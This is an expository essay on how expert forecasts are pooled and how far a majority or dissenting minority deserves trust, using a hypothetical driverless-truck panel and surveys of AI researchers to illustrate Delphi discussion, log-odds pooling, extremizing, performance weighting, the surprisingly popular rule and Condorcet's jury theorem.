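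Each expert first investigates the question alone and makes a private estimate. For a quantity, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies within the range. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates without names and leads a discussion of what the question means, what evidence is available and why the estimates differ. Afterwards each expert privately makes a second estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula, usually a simple average.

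In the truck panel, E could argue for 2066, listen to the replies and still write 2066 without having to defend it again. The organisers would have two estimates from every member, so they could report how much each member's estimate changed. The other four numbers could still influence E, who sees them before the discussion.

Experiments with questions that have known answers can show whether such influence helps. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students for facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, and had them answer each question five times. Only some saw other students' answers between attempts. Seeing them made the estimates more alike and the students more confident, but did not make the group's combined estimate more accurate. The students saw only numbers, so they could copy answers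 without learning the reasons for them.

Discussion gave a much better result in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018). Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, then had groups of five discuss some of them and agree on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first estimates. While talking, people could explain how they had reached a number and reject a method that made no sense.

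Whether a correct minority can persuade the majority depends heavily on whether it can prove its case. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks*, gave groups of five people mathematics problems. One member with the right answer was usually enough to persuade the other four, because they could check it. Panelists can't check a forecast for 2040 this way, so the majority can reject all of a dissenter's reasons without making an obvious mistake.

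*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments on the Delphi method. In 12 studies, Delphi panels were more accurate than a plain average of answers from people who hadn't interacted. They were less accurate in two studies and about equal in two. This is good evidence that exchanging anonymous answers helps on average. But many of the studies used students and questions whose answers people could look up, and an average improvement can include cases in which a correct minority gave way. The experiments don't establish how often that would happen among AI experts forecasting deployment ten years ahead.

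### What it means when a minority doesn't move

A minority that survives discussion deserves more confidence than before only if a mistaken minority would have been less likely to survive. Let $h$ be the probability that the minority is right before the discussion, $a$ the chance that it holds its position if it is right, and $b$ the chance that it holds its position if it is wrong. After it has held its position, the probability that it is right is

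$$\frac{h\,a}{h\,a+(1-h)\,b}.$$

Suppose a minority has a 20% chance of being right. If members respond well to arguments, the chance that the minority keeps its view might be 80% if it is right ($a$) and 40% if it is wrong ($b$). If it does keep its view, the probability that it is right rises to 33%. If members are stubborn, and $a$ and $b$ are both 90%, that probability stays at 20%. In the persuasion tournament, hardly anyone on either side changed their view, so the persistence of the specialists and the superforecasters is very little evidence of which group was right.

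On a panel where people readily conform, a correct minority may be almost as likely to give way as a mistaken one. If the minority adopts the majority's view, that is then only weak evidence that the view is correct.

Nobody can measure $a$ and $b$ directly, but a record of the discussion gives some indication of them. The minority's view gains some support if members on both sides changed their minds about other questions, which shows that arguments could move them. It gains more if the minority has specific information that the majority lacked, and the majority accepts the information but can't say why it doesn't matter. Minority members who have answered every objection with such information, and still privately write down the same date, are probably relying on more than loyalty to a first guess.

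Disagreement that comes from different starting assumptions resembles the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration. Each side can explain the other's case, both expect similar things in the next few years, and their reasons go back to different ideas about how the world usually works. If the minority view survives discussion in such a case, that isn't evidence for or against it, because the majority's assumptions have survived in the same way. More discussion is unlikely to help, so the organisers do better to publish both forecasts with the assumption behind each.

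Some lasting disagreements aren't about probability. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about AI debates on a popular podcast, separates disagreements over definitions, facts, causes and morals. Saeri and colleagues similarly interpret their own results, saying that who is vulnerable to a risk is mostly a factual question that better evidence could settle, while who should be responsible for it depends largely on values. A minority on a question of values may have a good case, but no future event will prove it right.

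In the truck panel, suppose E's reason for 2066 is that insurers in most states will demand ten years of accident data. The others hadn't considered this, and it leads A to move from 2038 to 2043. E's forecast then deserves more weight than it had in the first round, even though E is still outnumbered. But if E's reason is only that new technology always takes longer than engineers expect, and the others have heard this before and disagree, the discussion has given nobody a reason to change their opinion of E's date. A study of how long earlier changes in freight transport took would be more useful than a third round.

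## Rules for combining forecasts and what they do to a minority

After a panel's discussion, the organisers usually still want one number, which they get by applying a pooling rule to the panellists' answers. Dissenters can try to persuade their colleagues during the discussion, but the rule combines the answers mechanically, whatever arguments were made for them. Different rules applied to the same answers can produce anything from 4% to 37.5%.

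Suppose ten experts forecast in 2026 whether driverless trucks will be in wide use by 2030. Eight give a probability of 5% and two give 70%.

### Four rules for the same ten answers

The median is the middle answer or, with an even number of experts, the average of the two middle ones. Here both are 5%, so the median is 5%, and it would stay there whether the two dissenters said 6% or 100%. If two experts from the majority switched to the dissenters' answer, the median would still be 5%, but if four did, it would be 70%. Anyone who uses the median is assuming that an answer far from the others is more likely to be a mistake than a real insight. The median is useful when some respondents make typing errors, but it also removes the influence of a minority that knows something the majority doesn't.

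Many published AI forecasts are medians, including the headline figures from the Forecasting Research Institute. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* takes the median of its forecasters' medians and gets 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That figure hides the forecasters in the group who expect a much later date. A median can also hide a split between two large groups. Sarma and colleagues point out that one quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

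The mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of experts:

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i=\frac{8\times 5\%+2\times 70\%}{10}=18\% .$$

Picking one of the ten experts at random and adopting that expert's forecast would also give 18% on average. The mean therefore makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right and nobody can tell which one is. The dissenters make up a fifth of the panel but account for 14 of the 18 percentage points.

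A trimmed mean drops the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest answers before averaging. With the answers in order from $p_{(1)}$ to $p_{(n)}$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k}p_{(i)} .$$

For $k=1$ the result is $(7\times 5\%+70\%)/8$, or about 13%. The rule treats the extremes at both ends as equally suspect, but it removes one of eight identical answers at the low end and half of the minority at the high end. With $k=2$ it removes both dissenters, and the result is 5%.

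The fourth rule averages log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19 and 70% is odds of 7 to 3. The pooled probability $p^*$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} .$$

The logarithms are $-2.944$ for the majority and $0.847$ for the dissenters. Their average is $-2.19$, which converts back to about 10%.

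The pool uses logarithms because new evidence multiplies the odds, so on a logarithmic scale the strengths of separate pieces of evidence add up. If all the experts started with the same probability and then saw different evidence, the pool gives the probability that an expert would reach from evidence of average strength. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the advantage with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second. Each nearly rules out the bed they checked and divides the remaining probability equally between the other two. The mean gives the third bed just under 50%, while the log-odds pool gives it about 95%, which is far more sensible given what the two experts know together.

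The log-odds pool gives extra weight to a very low or very high probability, on the assumption that the expert has good reason to be that confident. In the last two columns of the table, only one side's answers change.

| Rule | Eight say 5%, two say 70% | The two say 99% instead | The eight say 0.5% instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Mean | 18% | 24% | 14% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answer | 13% | 17% | 9% |
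| Log-odds pool | 10% | 19% | 2% |

If the majority becomes more confident, the mean falls by only four points, but the log-odds pool falls from 10% to 2%, even though the dissenters still say 70%. Log-odds pooling can also favour dissenters. If they said 99.9% and the majority kept its original forecast, the pool would be 27%, which is above the mean. Some people use 5% to mean "very unlikely" and others use 0.5%, and under this rule that difference can affect the result more than what they know about trucks.

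If any expert says 0%, the log-odds pool is zero, unless another says 100%, in which case the formula has no answer. AI Impacts could not use the rule on the 2023 survey because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. One remedy is to raise every answer below some floor to that floor and lower every answer above some ceiling to that ceiling. AI Impacts found that with limits of about 10% and 90%, the log-odds pool was roughly the same as the mean. Similarly, if the truck panel's eight answers of 5% are raised to 10%, the log-odds pool is 17%, close to the mean of 18%. But those limits are hard to defend for a survey that asks people when the chance will reach 10% and 90%.

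According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, the log-odds pool typically beats the plain mean on real forecasts, although the plain mean often beats more elaborate rules that fit past data too closely. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviews research from many fields and finds no agreement on the best rule. It describes the gains from more advanced methods over the plain mean as marginal. Researchers can compare rules only on settled questions, so their results are weaker evidence about which rule suits a forecast for 2040.

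### Averaging curves and averaging dates

The AI Impacts surveys pool whole curves. For every year, Grace and colleagues take the mean of the probabilities on all the respondents' gamma curves:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t) .$$

We can see the effect on the truck panel by giving each member a gamma curve with $k=2$. Setting $\theta$ to 11.25 years for each of the eight and 1.64 years for each of the two keeps their probabilities for 2030 at 5% and 70%, as before.

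| | 10% chance by | Chance by 2030 | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight | 2032 | 5% | 2045 | 2070 |
| Each of the two | 2027 | 70% | 2029 | 2032 |
| Median of the ten curves | 2032 | 5% | 2045 | 2070 |
| Mean of the ten curves | 2028 | 18% | 2041 | 2067 |

The median curve is the majority's curve. The mean curve keeps the dissenters' early probability, because they are a fifth of the experts and their 70% for 2030 adds 14 points to the mean whatever the others think. But its 50% date is 2041, only four years earlier than the majority's. Someone told only that "experts expect driverless trucks by 2041" would not guess that the same curve gives an 18% chance of them by 2030. To preserve the minority's early probability, the organisers have to publish an early point on the curve as well as the 50% date, as Grace and colleagues do with their 10% chance of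 HLMI by 2027.

The 2023 answers resemble the invented ones. AI Impacts reports that people who gave probabilities for fixed periods put the chance of HLMI within ten years at a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. At least 15% of these respondents said 0%, and at least 15% said 50% or more. For full automation of labor within 20 years, the mean was 12.3%, about six times the median of 2%.

A minority that expects a very late date lowers the late end of the mean curve. The mean curve for full automation of labor reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2116, but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. By 2500 most respondents' curves are close to 100%, but a minority with much lower probabilities keeps the mean below 80%. For 2080 and 2100, AI Impacts found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The 2116 date therefore depends partly on how many respondents are in each cluster.

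Averaging the dates themselves would be far worse. In the group that named years, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years. The analysis counted "never" as 100 million years, so just four such answers would be enough to produce a mean that large.

A gamma curve can also misrepresent an individual dissenter, because it has only two adjustable numbers and generally can't pass through three points exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which removes nearly all of that person's doubt. AI Impacts judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. These errors made little difference to the pooled curve because most fits were acceptable, but they matter more to anyone studying the minority separately.

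AI Impacts prefers the median of the experts' curves to the mean, mainly because the median is the same whether one takes the middle probability in each year or the middle year for each probability. It has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement, but is much more confident that a survey should show the spread of answers. It calculated a median chance of 20% that machines could automate all tasks or occupations by 2048, but a quarter of experts put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

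### Pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%

An average can be too cautious when experts have different information, because it doesn't add their separate evidence together. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* shows this with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen the coin land heads once, so each gives the next flip a two-thirds chance of heads. If they saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be two-thirds. If they saw different flips, it should be three-quarters, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. The mean and the log-odds pool give two-thirds in both cases.

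Extremizing tries to correct this by moving the pooled forecast further from 50%. The usual method multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor $d$ greater than 1:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=d\,\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} .$$

In the coin example with different flips, a factor of about 1.6 gives the right answer. For the ten truck experts, a factor of 1.5 lowers the log-odds pool from 10% to about 4%, which is below anyone's own forecast. That could be right, because one sceptic may know that insurers are reluctant, another that a key sensor is in short supply and a third that several states plan new rules. If so, each would have gone below 5% after hearing the other two reasons.

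The right factor depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. If the ten had completely separate evidence and had all started at 50%, the factor would be ten and the pooled chance would be about one in three billion, which is not a credible forecast about trucks. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that Satopää and colleagues got good results on real forecasts with a factor of 2, which here would give a little over 1%.

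Theory also supports a small push away from 50%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for a closely related pooling rule, that such a push is more likely to help than to hurt if some forecasters know more than others, though it also shows that extremizing isn't certain to help. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) finds that the benefit is likely to be greatest when the forecasters' information overlaps little or not at all.

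AI experts' information probably overlaps a lot, because they read the same papers, see the same test results and hear the same company announcements. Suppose all eight sceptics rely on one industry report about truck production. They then have only one piece of evidence, and extremizing by a factor of 1.5 gives it even more weight than eight separate opinions. Counting them as one expert would be better, and it brings the log-odds pool to 40%. If the two dissenters also share a source and count as one, the pool falls to 26%. Members of a Delphi panel have read each other's reasons, so their final answers overlap even more than their first ones, and organisers have little justification for extremizing them.

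The formula also pushes away from 50%, which is right only if 50% is where the experts started. More generally, if $\ell_0$ is the log-odds of their common starting point and $\bar\ell$ is the average of their final log-odds, the extremized value is

$$\ell'=\ell_0+d\,(\bar\ell-\ell_0) .$$

Few technologies go from a handful of users to wide use in four years, so the experts might all have said 2% before looking at the evidence on trucks. In that case all ten, even the sceptics at 5%, have found reasons to think wide use more likely. A factor of 1.5 then raises the pool from 10% to 21%, whereas with a starting point of 10% the pool would hardly move. So two organisers could use the same answers and the same factor but report 4% and 21%, because they assumed different starting points and neither had asked the experts for theirs.

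Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, prove that a better formula can't solve this problem. In their model, experts have independent evidence and share a starting point, but the person who pools their forecasts doesn't know what that starting point is. As the number of experts grows, no rule can be guaranteed to do noticeably better than always answering 50%, because the right answer can depend heavily on the starting point. If the truck panel's evidence were fully independent, a starting point of 50% would make wide use almost impossible, as calculated above, while a starting point of 2% would make it more than 99.999% likely. This is a worst-case result, so a rule may still do well in practice, but it suggests that organisers should ask for the starting point. Before showing experts anything about trucks, they could ask them to estimate how often comparable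 technologies spread that fast.

Arieli and colleagues also describe two experts who each say 50%, although together they could settle the question. In the case of trucks, one might know which of two safety standards the regulator will choose, and the other might know which of the two the leading truck meets. Neither fact alone would move a forecast away from 50%, so no formula can recover the answer from the two forecasts, but the experts could work it out in a short conversation.

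Extremizing a whole curve most reduces the influence of people who expect an early date. Suppose the pooled curve gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2055. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 changes these to 3.6%, 50% and 96.4%. The chance of arrival by 2030 falls by almost two-thirds, but a reader who sees only the headline date of 2040 would notice no change. Organisers who extremize should publish the original curve too.

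### Giving more weight to experts who did well on a test

All the rules so far count every expert equally. The alternative is a weighted mean,

$$\bar p_w=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,p_i ,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1 ,$$

in which better forecasters have larger weights. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed the best-known way to set the weights and called it the classical model. McAndrew and colleagues credit it with many applications.

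The experts first answer seed questions, to which the organisers know the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't. In a typical study they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. The true values of a well-calibrated expert should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45% of the time, and above the 95th percentile 5% of the time. If $q_j$ are these expected shares and $s_j$ are the shares observed over $N$ questions, the calibration score is

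$$C=\Pr\!\left(\chi^2_3\ \ge\ 2N\sum_{j=1}^{4}s_j\ln\frac{s_j}{q_j}\right) .$$

($\chi^2_3$ is a standard statistical distribution for this kind of comparison.) The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

The model also rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can be well calibrated and still too vague to be useful. The information score is

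$$I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{4}q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{r_{mj}} ,$$

where $r_{mj}$ is the share that interval $j$ would contain if one spread the probability for question $m$ evenly over a range wide enough to include everybody's answers. An expert's weight is proportional to $C\times I$. If $C$ is below a cut-off, the weight is zero.

If the true answers to 20 seed questions fall in an expert's four intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, the expert's calibration score is 1, while an overconfident expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006. Narrower ranges rarely make up for a difference that large, because information scores vary much less between experts. In practice, the model often gives most of the weight to a few experts.

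A test of this kind can be the only way for a minority to get more weight than its share of the panel. If the two dissenters on the truck panel earned half the total weight, the weighted mean would be $0.5\times 70\%+0.5\times 5\%=37.5\%$. If both fell below the cut-off, it would be 5%, and if only they passed, it would be 70%. The seed questions can therefore affect the result more than the experts' answers about trucks do.

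Researchers disagree about how well the model works. Its users rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about, so most tests compare weighted and unweighted panels on the seed questions. If the same seed questions set the weights, the comparison favours the model. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others and checked the forecast for the missing one. The weighted panel did better than the unweighted one in 9 of 14 studies, which would happen by chance about a fifth of the time even if the weights were useless. Cooke objected that the test is biased against his model, because leaving out a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight for exactly that question.

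Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) answered part of this criticism in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. For each of 33 studies, they divided the seed questions in every possible 80/20 split, set the weights with the 80% and tested them on the 20%. The weighted panel did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which is very unlikely to be luck. It did better in 32 when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, which is an easier test.

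This is good evidence that experts who do well on some seed questions do better on similar ones. It doesn't show that they do better on the questions the study was meant to answer, which are usually harder and further from everyday data. Questions about AI in 2040 differ greatly from seed questions in both respects.

Short-range AI questions are the obvious way to test forecasters. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. A dozen such questions a year would soon separate careful forecasters from careless ones. Organisers would have to record when each person answered, because new results can arrive during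 a survey. METR, which runs the benchmark, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, near the end of this one, so members who answered later could use a result that earlier respondents had not seen.

Skill at forecasting test results may not carry over to deployment. For 2025, the combined forecasts in the AI Futures Project's survey were about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue, which is closer to a measure of deployment. The questions also depend on each other. In a year of fast progress, everyone who expects fast progress looks well calibrated on all 12 questions, even though the 12 results amount to only one or two independent tests. The calibration formula treats the questions as independent, so it would give these people far too much weight.

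Questions about past technologies could cover longer periods. Experts could estimate what share of American factories used industrial robots 15 years after the first sale, or how many years passed before containers carried half of a given port's cargo. These questions test judgment about deployment, and they don't all depend on one year's progress in AI. But some people will remember the answers, and estimating the past is easier than forecasting because the outcome is already settled.

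A reasonable compromise is to use both kinds of question and let the weights depend on the forecast horizon. An expert's record on one-year questions could count heavily for a forecast about 2028 and only a little for one about 2040. Organisers should also publish the equally weighted mean, so that readers can see how much the test changes the result.

### Choosing the answer that is more common than people expect

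If a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people will wrongly say yes. (The capital is Harrisburg.) They expect most others to agree. Those who know the right answer also expect most others to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. Nearly everyone therefore underestimates how many people will say no, and that underestimate can reveal the right answer even when most of the crowd is wrong.

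Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) proposed a rule for choosing among a group's answers in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The rule picks the answer that is more common than the group predicted, which Prelec and his colleagues call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Suppose the ten truck experts have to answer yes or no to wide use by 2030. Eight say no and two say yes. If the eight predict on average that 10% of the panel will say yes, and the two predict 20%, the overall prediction is

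$$0.8\times 10\%+0.2\times 20\%=12\% .$$

In fact 20% say yes, so the rule picks yes even though four in five say no. If the votes stayed the same but the predictions were 25% and 40%, the average would be 28% and the rule would pick no. In the first case, the dissenters may know about large truck orders that they think few colleagues have heard of, while in the second, everyone knows the argument for yes and most have rejected it.

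McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, explain how a majority of sensible people can be wrong. Suppose there are two possible states of the world, A and B, equally likely at the start. Evidence for A reaches 80% of people if A is true, but also 70% if B is true. Anyone who sees it should think A slightly more likely, with a probability of $0.8/(0.8+0.7)$, or about 53%. If B is true, 70% of people will see the evidence and vote for A, the wrong answer.

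People who saw the misleading evidence expect about 75% to vote for A, and people who didn't see it expect 74%, but only 70% do. B is therefore more popular than predicted, so the rule correctly picks B. Counting votes would wrongly pick A however large the crowd was, because the misleading evidence is common whether A or B is correct.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on questions about state capitals, general knowledge and the prices of artworks, and on dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions. It made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. McCoy and Prelec later developed a version that gives a probability for each answer instead of choosing one, and reported that it compared well with other statistical models on data from seven studies.

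In all these experiments the right answer already existed, and usually some people had good evidence for it. The mathematical guarantee also holds only if the existing evidence is enough to settle the question. A forecast for 2030 may not meet that condition, because the outcome could depend on a fatal crash in 2028, which no expert can know about in 2026. At best the rule can then identify the side that present evidence favours, and that side might have only a 55% chance of being right.

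The rule also needs many respondents. In the example with A and B, the result depended on a gap of five percentage points between votes and predictions. About 340 people must respond for that gap to be twice the sampling error, and on a panel of ten, one person's vote changes the result by ten points. The large surveys of AI researchers have enough respondents, but most expert panels don't.

A view can also be more common than people expect for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as the fear of ridicule that an academic described to Field and colleagues. If people who expect rapid progress keep quiet at work, their colleagues will underestimate their number, and the rule will favour rapid progress whether or not it is likely. Conversely, the early dates given by the heads of large AI companies are constantly in the news, so experts may overestimate how many colleagues agree with them, and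 the rule will then count against early dates. To use the rule on AI forecasts, organisers would have to know why people had misjudged how common a view was.

Predictions about other people's answers have the advantage that organisers can check them the same day. Prelec's 2004 payment scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, uses this, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes it as a way to reward forecasts about the distant future. The scheme pays people for predicting the group's answers accurately and for giving answers that are more common than the group predicted. Under its assumptions, nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. A panel could therefore pay its members this year for forecasts about 2040, but the payments would only encourage honesty, not show who was right.

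LEAP's members have already predicted how many of their colleagues will choose each scenario in 2030. The surprisingly popular rule would require them to predict how their colleagues answer today. That is a small addition to a survey, and panels could try the rule first on questions that will be settled within a year. They could then count how often the rule picked a minority's answer and how often that answer was correct.

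## When a majority of experts is evidence

A pooling rule combines experts' answers without accounting for how the experts came to agree. To judge how far to trust a majority, a reader needs to know how they came to agree and how often similar majorities have been right.

### Condorcet's argument

The classic argument for trusting majorities comes from the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member of a group picks the correct answer with the same probability $p$, which is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares their judgments to repeated tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. With an odd number $n$ of members, the majority is right with probability

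$$\sum_{h>n/2}\binom{n}{h}p^{h}(1-p)^{n-h} .$$

If each expert is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 experts is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

Someone reading a survey has a slightly different problem. They already know how the experts voted and want the probability that this particular majority is right. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, works it out with Bayes's rule. If $s$ is the probability of the claim before anyone votes, and $m$ is the number of votes for it minus the number against, the probability afterwards is

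$$\frac{s\,p^{m}}{s\,p^{m}+(1-s)(1-p)^{m}} .$$

If each expert is right with probability $p$, each vote in favour of a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by $p/(1-p)$, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Opposing votes therefore cancel, leaving only the surplus. For experts who are right 60% of the time, the factor is 1.5. An 80 to 20 split leaves a surplus of 60 votes, which multiplies the odds by $1.5^{60}$, or about 37 billion. A reader who began with even odds should be practically certain that the 80 are right.

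List's example of two juries also shows a strange consequence of the formula. A vote of 507 to 493 supports its verdict better than a vote of 12 to 0, because the majority leads by 14 votes rather than 12.

A hundred independent experts who are each right 60% of the time should split about 60 to 40. At least 80 of them would choose the right answer in only about one panel in 60,000. An 80 to 20 split therefore suggests that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. The experts may be right much more often than 60% of the time, or something may have led them to the same answer.

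### A hundred experts who count as five

When experts share sources, their errors are correlated. For the average of $n$ forecasts with equal variances, in which every pair has correlation $r$, the variance is the same as for a smaller number of independent forecasts:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r} .$$

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent experts is 4.8. Adding more experts can never raise it above $1/r$, which here is five. An 80 to 20 split among 100 such experts is therefore worth roughly a 4 to 1 split among five independent ones. That surplus of three votes multiplies the odds by $1.5^3$, or about 3.4, which raises a 50% probability to only about 77%.

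| Correlation between experts | Effective number out of 100 | Effective number out of 2,778 | Chance that an 80% majority of the 100 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,778 | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 97 | over 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 62% |

The last column starts from even odds and includes fractions of a vote, so it gives 76% where the rounded calculation gives 77%. The third column uses the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers. At a correlation of 0.2, going from 100 people to 2,778 adds the equivalent of about 0.2 independent experts.

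The starting probability matters much more when the votes are such weak evidence. If only 2% of comparable technologies have spread as fast as the majority predicts, a 4 to 1 split in favour raises the probability from 2% to about 6%.

These figures are a rough guide, because the formula describes the variance of averages, and yes-or-no votes with the same correlation can depend on each other in many ways. For example, two panels might each have 100 experts who are individually right 60% of the time, with a correlation of one third between any two members. On the first panel, all members copy one person's answer a third of the time, and the rest of the time they all judge independently. An 80 to 20 split rules out copying, which would have produced a unanimous vote, so the 80 are almost certainly right. On the second panel, all members see the same evidence. Two-thirds of the time it is good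 and 80% of them answer correctly, and the rest of the time it is misleading and only 20% do. An 80 to 20 split is typical in both situations, so the 80 have only a two-thirds chance of being right.

AI experts probably resemble the second panel more than the first. They see the same test results and company announcements, so a fault in one popular benchmark can mislead thousands of people who have never met. They also learned similar methods, often from the same textbooks and supervisors, and colleagues at the same company all gain when its value rises. These influences remain even when experts vote in secret.

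### Opinion leaders and misleading evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter, describe a result that shows how little copying it takes to cancel the benefit of numbers. Suppose each member of a large group follows an opinion leader with probability $f$ and otherwise judges independently. If the leader is wrong, only a share $(1-f)p$ of the group will be right. That share is above one half only if

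$$f<1-\frac{1}{2p} .$$

If experts who judge for themselves are right 60% of the time, and more than a sixth of the panel instead follows a leader, the majority of a very large panel will be wrong whenever the leader is wrong. If the leader is also right 60% of the time, the majority will be right 60% of the time.

Misleading evidence also limits how reliable a majority can be. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that experts' judgments are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences them in common, such as shared evidence. But sometimes that evidence points the wrong way, and then most experts will be wrong. It is therefore hard to justify both of Condorcet's assumptions at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann prefer a version of his theorem in which the experts do well more often than badly. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off below 100%. As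 the number of experts grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the shared evidence is sound, plus half the chance that it favours neither side.

Discussion can make a panel more accurate even when it makes the experts less independent, so organisers shouldn't always keep experts apart. A majority of five independent experts who are each right 60% of the time is right about 68% of the time. If a discussion makes all five think alike but raises their accuracy to 75%, the majority is right 75% of the time.

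The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be right. If one dissenter is right 80% of the time, that person's vote multiplies the odds in favor of their answer by 4, while the votes of three colleagues who are each right 60% of the time together multiply the odds against it by 3.4. The dissenter is then slightly more likely to be right than the three, with a probability of 54%. To weight votes this way, a reader would need good evidence of who is the better forecaster.

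### What a follower's vote is worth

Philosophers have discussed the same problem from the point of view of a layperson who has to choose between experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers several kinds of evidence the layperson can use, including the experts' arguments, their biases, their track records and how many other experts agree with them. He is wary of the last kind. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, the agreement of a thousand followers is no better evidence than the guru's word alone.

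Goldman puts the point in terms of probabilities. Suppose expert X already believes a claim H, and then we learn that Y believes it too. Y's agreement supports H only if

$$P(\text{Y agrees}\mid \text{X believes H, and H is true})>P(\text{Y agrees}\mid \text{X believes H, and H is false}) .$$

A slavish follower agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so the probability of agreement is 1 either way and the agreement adds no evidence. For Y's agreement to add evidence, Y doesn't have to be fully independent of X, but must be somewhat more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. For example, a researcher who would repeat any date given by the head of an AI company adds no evidence for that date. A researcher who first heard the date from the same person, but would have rejected it if test results had contradicted it, adds some evidence.

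In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2006) accepts that it is often a bad idea to decide which experts to believe by counting them. But he argues that an opinion can add weight even if it depends on someone else's, and that Goldman's formal argument to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption.

One way the principle could fail is that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be a careful forecaster, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The adviser predicts driverless trucks by 2040. If the claim had even odds to begin with, it now has a 70% chance of being true. Then we learn that Y, who knows nothing about trucks, has adopted the adviser's view. If Y follows 80% of careful forecasters but only 20% of guessers, the adviser is now 80% likely to be careful, and the probability of the claim rises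 to

$$0.8\times 90\%+0.2\times 50\%=82\% .$$

Y adds evidence about the adviser but none about trucks. More followers like Y could raise the probability towards 90% but not past it, because even a careful forecaster is wrong one time in ten.

Goldman could reply that someone who chooses advisers so well isn't a slavish follower. In that case, what matters in practice is how the followers chose. If an engineer accepts a test result after checking the method, that is useful evidence that the test is sound, but it isn't useful evidence if a thousand people accept the result because it was in the news.

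Finnur Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018) that disagreement among experts can be a reason to trust what they agree on. If they argue openly about some questions, they are less likely to have reached their shared view through pressure to conform.

For example, suppose a reader sees a large majority of experts agree and thinks it equally likely that the experts think for themselves or conform. If such majorities are right 95% of the time when experts think for themselves and 60% of the time when they conform, this one has a 77.5% chance of being right. The reader then learns that the same experts disagree sharply on a related question. If such disagreement is four times as likely among experts who think for themselves as among those who conform, the chance that the majority is right rises to 88%.

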